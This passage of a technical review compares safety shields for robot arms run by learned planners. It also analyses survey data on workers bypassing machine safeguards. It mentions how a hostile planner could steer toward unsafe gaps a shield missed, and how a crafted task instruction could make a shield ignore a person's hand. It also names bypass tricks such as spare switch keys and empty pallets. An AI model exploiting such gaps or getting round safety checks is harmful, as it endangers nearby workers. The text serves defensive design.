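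That would be a small loss in exchange for a limit that does not depend on the arms obeying a slow-down command, but the spheres are probably too small. The settings allow the arm 0.01 seconds and 5 millimetres to stop. An arm moving at 1 metre per second would have to brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

With those settings, the sphere's radius at 1 metre per second is about 0.59 metres. If the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, as the pallet robot does, it needs 0.2 seconds and 0.1 metres to stop, and the radius becomes 1.06 metres. Small arms can brake harder, so the correct radius may lie between these two values. Somebody would have to measure the arm's stopping time and repeat the comparison before relying on the 11%.

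The zone also uses the same neural network as the slow-down monitor, so even with correct stopping times, the limit would hold only for people the network detects.

### Shields that make collisions rarer

Other shields reduce collisions a good deal without setting a limit that holds for every planner. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works on different arms with little adjustment. At each step, the shield samples about a thousand joint positions near the current one and tests them for collisions in a simulator. It then cuts away regions with collisions until few enough samples in the remaining region collide. If the planner commands a movement that could take the arm out of that region, the shield shortens the movement but keeps its direction.

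The guarantee is statistical. With the experimental settings, it should give 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the region's volume is unsafe. The proof requires at least 2,119 samples per test for this, but the experiments used 1,024, so the stated guarantee does not strictly cover them.

A small unsafe volume makes a collision unlikely only if the planner picks movements evenly from the region. A hostile planner could head for the unsafe 2%. The shield makes this harder by placing extra samples around the intended movement. When a person used a hand controller to try to steer the arm into obstacles, the shield repeatedly deflected it. That is encouraging, but the person did not know which parts of the region the samples had missed.

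In 200 simulated runs of an arm picking a can out of a cluttered bin, the shield reduced the share of time steps spent in collision from 31.3% to 0.04%. The arm completed 66% of its tasks with the shield, 73% without it, and 53% with an earlier shield with formal guarantees.

Part of the advantage comes from the shield moving the arm toward the middle of the region it has, away from obstacles, when it cannot find a verified region in time. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced this reaction with a stop, the arm got stuck near obstacles and its success rate dropped to 44%.

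On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the unshielded planner made contact in all 25 runs and the shielded one in none. Shielding lowered the success rate from 52% to 44% and lengthened a successful run from 54 seconds to 97. The method assumes that objects stay almost still, so it does not cover people walking past, which Beaudin and colleagues leave to future work.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a shield around a learned model for household tasks. The shield uses a depth camera to locate obstacles and predicts where the gripper and the object it is holding will go. If a planned series of movements comes too close to an obstacle, the arm carries out only the part before that point. If even the first movement is too close, the arm backs away.

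The shield was tested with four learned planners, each in 900 simulated runs, half of them with human hands in the scene. The table shows the share of runs with at least one safety violation.

| Planner | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| VLAct | 69.3% | 26.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 17.2% |
| π0.5 | 71.1% | 22.7% |
| π0.5 with safety training | 52.6% | 6.1% |

The shield helped every planner. The share of runs that succeeded without a violation at least doubled for the first three planners, for example from 6.7% to 14.6% with π0.5, but barely changed for the safety-trained model, from 25.3% to 25.6%. On a real robot with an obstacle in the way, the number of contact-free runs rose from 0 to 20 out of 20.

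But the remaining violation rate was four times as high with the worst planner as with the best. In the runs with hands, π0.5 still had violations 28% of the time, compared with 4% after safety training. The 6.1% therefore applies to one planner with one shield, and a worse planner could exceed it.

The shield uses the task instruction to infer which objects the robot is supposed to touch, and removes them from its list of obstacles. If someone wrote an instruction that named a person's hand as the destination, the shield might stop treating the hand as an obstacle. Each perception update also takes about 0.17 seconds, during which a person can walk 0.27 metres.

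### Comparing the designs

The throughput figures for these designs use different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Even for a stop on a fixed zone, the figures vary widely. In the SARA experiments, the arm completed only 6.8% of its movement. In Neuromeka's replay, a fixed stop margin made production take 23% longer, so output was still about 81% of the maximum. The pallet cell, with made-up but plausible numbers, loses about 6% of its shift. Most of the difference comes from how much time people spend near the arm.

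Some figures also measure different things. The 60% saving from replanning applies to single movements with an operator nearby, not to a whole shift, and the results for the household-task shields count completed tasks rather than time.

In the table, "nothing" in the planner column means the planner may issue any command through its normal interface. All the designs also need working sensors and brakes.

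| Design | Needs from the planner | Assumes about people | Assumes about equipment and surroundings | Same limit for every planner? | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed field, manual reset | Nothing | Walk at up to 1.6 m/s | Someone checks the cell before the reset | Yes | Loses 6% of a shift (pallet example) |
| Fixed field, automatic restart | Nothing | Walk at up to 1.6 m/s | Sensors cover every place a person can stand | Yes | Loses about 1% (pallet example) |
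| Slow-down request with a small field | Slows when asked | Walk at up to 1.6 m/s | The ordinary controller works | No | No figure |
| Neuromeka's slow-down monitor | Keeps to its usual movements | Keep their faces clear | The network detects people | No | 9% longer production time |
| Monitored speed | Nothing | Walk at up to 1.6 m/s | Speed measurement covers the whole arm | Yes | Depends on where people walk |
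| Speed-dependent field (MiR250) | Nothing | Keep their feet clear | Speed and load signals are right | Yes | No figure |
| Muting by wired sensors | Nothing | Cannot pass beside the load | Every load blocks the opening | Yes | Saves up to 0.9% (pallet example) |
| Muting on request, with a speed limit (MiR250) | Mutes only at docks | Can step out of the way | The speed limit works | No, rises to slow crushing | No figure |
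| Field sized from a forecast | Moves as it did during data collection | Move as they did in the data | The data fit the site | No | No figure |
| Field chosen from a map of people's positions | Nothing | Walk at up to 1.6 m/s | A safety function limits speed | Yes | 9% more output |
| Planner that anticipates its shield (SHARP) | Nothing | Drive within their car's physical limits | The model of both cars is right | Yes | At least 16% better planning performance |
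| Shield that expects others to brake | Nothing | Act to avoid a collision | Both cars can brake as assumed | Yes, for attentive people | No figure |
| Replanner above a safety module | Nothing | Walk at up to 1.6 m/s | The module is safety-rated | Yes | Up to 60% less time per movement |
| Shield that stops before contact | Nothing | Move at up to 1.6 or 2.0 m/s | Position errors and delays stay within bounds | Yes | 59% of unshielded movement |
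| SARA shield | Nothing | Also do not move into harmful contact | The map is complete and a force reaction works | Yes, gentle contact | 93% of unshielded movement |
| Neuromeka's moving stop zone | Nothing | Move at up to 2.0 m/s | The network detects people and stopping times are right | Only with realistic stopping times | 11% longer production time |
| X-Safe | Does not seek out unsafe gaps | Stay out of the area | Objects are known and almost still | No | 66% of tasks completed, 73% unshielded |
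| CarryOn | Rarely heads for obstacles | Move slowly | The instruction is honest and the camera sees the obstacles | No | Violation-free success almost unchanged for the safety-trained planner, at least doubled for the other three |

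## Whether a strict safeguard that people bypass still sets a bound

A safeguard limits the worst case only while it is working. In a factory, workers may bypass the scanner because it keeps stopping the arm, and the arm can then hit a person at full speed. A weaker safeguard that workers leave switched on might protect them better.

This argument for convenience has three premises:

- People often bypass strict safeguards.
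- They do so mainly because of the stops.
- They leave gentler safeguards alone.

### How often people bypass safeguards

The best-known figure for how many machine safeguards people bypass comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for Germany's accident insurers. It collected 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or workplace safety professionals. Respondents estimated that people had defeated an average of 14% of safeguards permanently and 23% temporarily, which add up to 37%.

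These figures are opinions rather than counts, and the respondents disagreed widely. Safety professionals, who know their own companies best, estimated the total at about 32%. The team had considered a full survey of actual machines, but the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a later survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. On average, they estimated that 27% of machines in the companies they supervised had defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and 17% temporarily.

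The drop from 37% to 27% does not show that bypassing has declined. The earlier question was about safeguards and the later one about machines, although a press release carried by DGUV gives the 37% as a share of machines too. The later survey also covered more industries, and its estimate for wood and metal processing was still almost 40% of machines. The organisers recruited respondents partly through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject.

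Still, two surveys about 16 years apart both suggest that bypassing is common. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news report on the later survey, reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards. It is less certain how far this applies to robot cells, because only five of the 202 tampered-with machines that Apfeld and colleagues examined were robots. Most were machine tools and presses, where the operator stands at the machine all day and works around a door.

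### Whether stops are the reason

Speed is a large part of why people defeat safeguards. When Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about the motive, 43% of the reasons given concerned time (working faster, pressure to perform or higher output). Another 15% concerned convenience.

The results for the 202 machines are less favourable to the argument. Respondents rated how much each safeguard got in the way, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Blocking the view of the work scored 2.6, slowing the work 2.01 and interrupting the process 1.98. A scanner on the open side of the pallet cell doesn't block the view, so the main complaint about machine-tool doors doesn't apply to it.

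How often people defeat safeguards also depends on the task. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52% named set-up and 51% named repair. Of 82 machines that people had tampered with for special tasks such as set-up, 63 had no suitable safe mode. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article on the earlier study, therefore calls for designs that reduce the incentive to defeat safeguards.

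People often leave a safeguard bypassed after one of these jobs is finished. In 69% of the cases that Apfeld and colleagues examined, nobody restored the safeguard for automatic running. In the pallet cell, a technician might disable the scanner to stand near the arm and correct a gripping position, then leave it disabled for the next shift. Graded slowing during production would not prevent this, because passers-by were not the reason for the bypass.

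Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus of German system integrators, the companies that build robot cells for factories. In that survey, 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. The standard they named most often was ISO/TS 15066, the specification for shared workspaces.

This is good evidence of commercial pressure but only indirect evidence about bypassing. An integrator who finds the rules restrictive can build a slower cell or put up a fence instead of bypassing the safeguard. The complaints were also partly about paperwork, since 44% of the reported implementation problems concerned the risk assessment.

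### Whether people leave gentler safeguards alone

Nobody appears to have tested this premise directly. Such a test would give similar crews the same robot, with a hard stop for some and graded slowing for others, and record how often each crew disabled its safeguard. Neither German survey made that comparison.

The closest evidence compares types of hardware. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors with a switch. The figure was 32% for fixed guards and 15% for protective devices, which include light barriers, pressure mats and two-hand controls. DGUV attributes the low figure for protective devices to people generally finding them less of a hindrance.

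Apfeld and colleagues similarly argue that a sensor which acts only when somebody is in danger gives people no reason to bypass it. In their sample, five of the 279 defeated safeguards were light barriers or light curtains and none were laser scanners, though scanners may have been rare on those machines. Sensors are also harder to defeat than door switches, which people often bypassed by unscrewing the matching key and leaving it plugged into the switch. According to the study, switch manufacturers admitted privately that they sold many more of these keys than switches.

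Even if convenience explains the difference, that isn't a reason to prefer graded slowing to a hard stop. A light barrier normally triggers a hard stop, so the strict version of the pallet cell, which uses a scanner, already belongs to the group of safeguards that people defeat least.

Convenience features can also make bypassing easier. Von Pfeil describes conveyor openings where the goods travel in mesh containers, which muting sensors detect unreliably. Some factories let the pallet underneath trigger the muting instead, which the standard does not permit. Anyone can then disable the light curtain by placing an empty pallet in the opening.

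### Comparing a bypassed stop with a slow-down request

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose the hard stop is out of action for a fraction *b* of the time, and a slow-down request that no safety function enforces fails with probability *p* each time a person approaches. If both failures have the same consequences, the gentler design leaves people unprotected less often when:

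p < b

Treating the consequences as equal is a fair approximation for the pallet cell. If someone bypasses the scanner, the arm can hit a person at 2.0 metres per second. If the cell has only the small stop field and the arm ignores a slow-down request, it hits them at 1.7 metres per second or more.

The surveys do not measure *b*, but if one cell in ten has a permanently disabled scanner, *b* averages at least 10% across cells. The pallet cell has 17,600 crossings a year. A slow-down request could plausibly fail once in 1,000 times because of ordinary faults such as lost messages.

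| Safeguard | Planner | Unprotected crossings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop, disabled 10% of the time | Any | 1,760 |
| Slow-down request | Slows when asked, apart from ordinary faults | About 18 |
| Slow-down request | Ignores every request | 17,600 |

With a well-behaved planner, the gentler design is about 100 times better than the bypassed hard stop. If the planner ignores every slow-down request, *p* is 1 and the gentler design is ten times worse. The two designs perform equally well when the planner ignores about one request in ten.

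The calculation so far assumes that nobody bypasses the gentler safeguard. If people disable it for a fraction *b′* of the time, it comes out ahead only when:

p < (b − b′) / (1 − b′)

With *b* at 10% and *b′* at 5%, *p* has to be below about 5% for the gentler safeguard to do better. If people disable both safeguards equally often, the gentler one cannot do better, however reliable the slow-down is. The case for it therefore depends on people disabling it less often, which is the premise with the least evidence.

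A misbehaving planner can also affect *b* by causing needless stops until somebody loses patience and disables the scanner. A log showing whether a person or the arm's own behaviour caused each stop would help, because workers could then report the planner instead of blaming the scanner.

### Expected harm and the worst case

The comparison of *b* with *p* is about expected harm, which is an average over the planners and the days when things go wrong. An insurer covering thousands of cells that run fixed scripts could reasonably choose safeguards this way. If the scripts slow the robot when signaled and the hard stops are disabled a tenth of the time, fewer people would get hurt with the gentler design.

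A company about to replace its script with a learned model has no reliable value of *p* for the new planner, so it needs a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on the planner.

A bypassed hard stop doesn't provide that worst case either. If the set of faults *F* includes a disabled scanner, *B* is a full-speed collision for both designs. If *F* excludes it, the hard stop keeps *B* at zero, but only while the scanner works. That condition depends on people and hardware, so a supervisor can check it by walking into the field and seeing whether the arm stops. No comparable test can establish that a learned model will slow down the next time somebody approaches.

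The safeguards also differ in how many cells can lose protection at once. Workers bypass scanners one cell at a time, so if *b* is 10%, about a hundred of a thousand cells are unprotected at any moment. If all thousand run the same model, one bad software update can make every slow-down request fail on the same day.

### Treating a bypass as a fault

Designers and managers can reduce *b*. Under EU machinery law, as quoted by IBF Solutions, protective devices must not be easy to bypass and should obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. According to Pilz's *Protection against manipulation*, the standard EN ISO 14119 covers measures against defeating the switches on movable guards.

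In practice, safeguards have often been easy to bypass. People needed an average of 12 minutes to defeat a safeguard on the machines in the 2006 study, and about three quarters of the bypasses required no special tool or part. A safety officer at a toolmaker told Apfeld and colleagues that a determined employee could defeat any safeguard, however elaborate. A designer should therefore also plan to detect a bypass quickly.

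This is fairly easy in the pallet cell because people enter the field five times an hour on average. If they arrive at random, a gap of more than two hours between detections should occur less than once a year. The safety controller could stop the arm after such a gap and require someone to test the scanner. Breaks and quiet shifts would cause more false alarms, so the designer would have to adjust the limit.

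If somebody disabled the scanner once a month and the check detected it after two hours, *b* would fall to about 0.7%, or 120 unprotected crossings a year. That is still more than the 18 with a slow-down request and a well-behaved planner, but a planner that ignores requests cannot raise that number to 17,600. The planner must not be able to write to the check, and the check itself needs protection from being bypassed.

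DGUV also found permanently defeated safeguards on 10.9% of machines in companies where a superior had known of a bypass, compared with 5.7% where no superior had. Bypasses had caused accidents at 37% of the first group of companies and 18% of the others. These are correlations, and careless companies may differ in other ways too. Permanent bypasses are particularly dangerous to people who don't know about them, and about 5% of the operators in the 2006 study did not know that somebody had tampered with their machine.

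### Removing the motive, and where there is no room

Monitored speed and automatic restart with full sensor coverage also give people less reason to bypass the safeguard, and neither requires the designer to trust the planner.

The cell needs a separate safe mode for set-up and troubleshooting. Some respondents in the 2006 study asked for a mode that runs the machine slowly while the operator holds an enabling switch. In the pallet cell, a safety function could limit the arm to a low speed in this mode and stop it when the technician releases the switch. The technician could then watch the gripper from close by without disabling the scanner. The speed limit would have to be well below 0.25 metres per second for an arm this heavy.

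This reply fails when the cell has too little space or the arm carries too much weight. If a heavier load halves the pallet arm's deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the separation distance at full speed grows from 1.6 to 2.6 metres. Monitored speed also needs a longer grace period, about 0.8 seconds, so the outer zone has to begin about 5.5 metres away instead of 3.4.

If the only walkway runs 1 metre from the arm, neither distance fits. An enforced design could keep the field at 1 metre by limiting the loaded arm to about 0.7 metres per second at all times. If the arm previously spent a tenth of each shift moving at 2.0 metres per second, that work alone would take about 85 minutes longer. The 40 stops with a manual reset took up only 30 minutes, so people would have a stronger motive for removing the speed limit than they had for disabling the scanner.

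The case for an unenforced slow-down is strongest in a cell with a heavy arm and no room for a fence, because every enforced alternative to a fence has serious drawbacks there. But the lack of space doesn't make the planner any more likely to comply, and a heavy arm does more damage if it doesn't slow down. The distinction between expected and worst-case harm still applies, and detecting a bypass is still an option.

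A fixed fence along the walkway would let the arm run at full speed, since people could no longer walk into its reach. But the fence would still need a gate for maintenance, and people defeat movable guards more often than any other type. So the gate would need a lock that holds until the arm has stopped, a switch that is hard to bypass, and a safe mode for the technician who goes inside.
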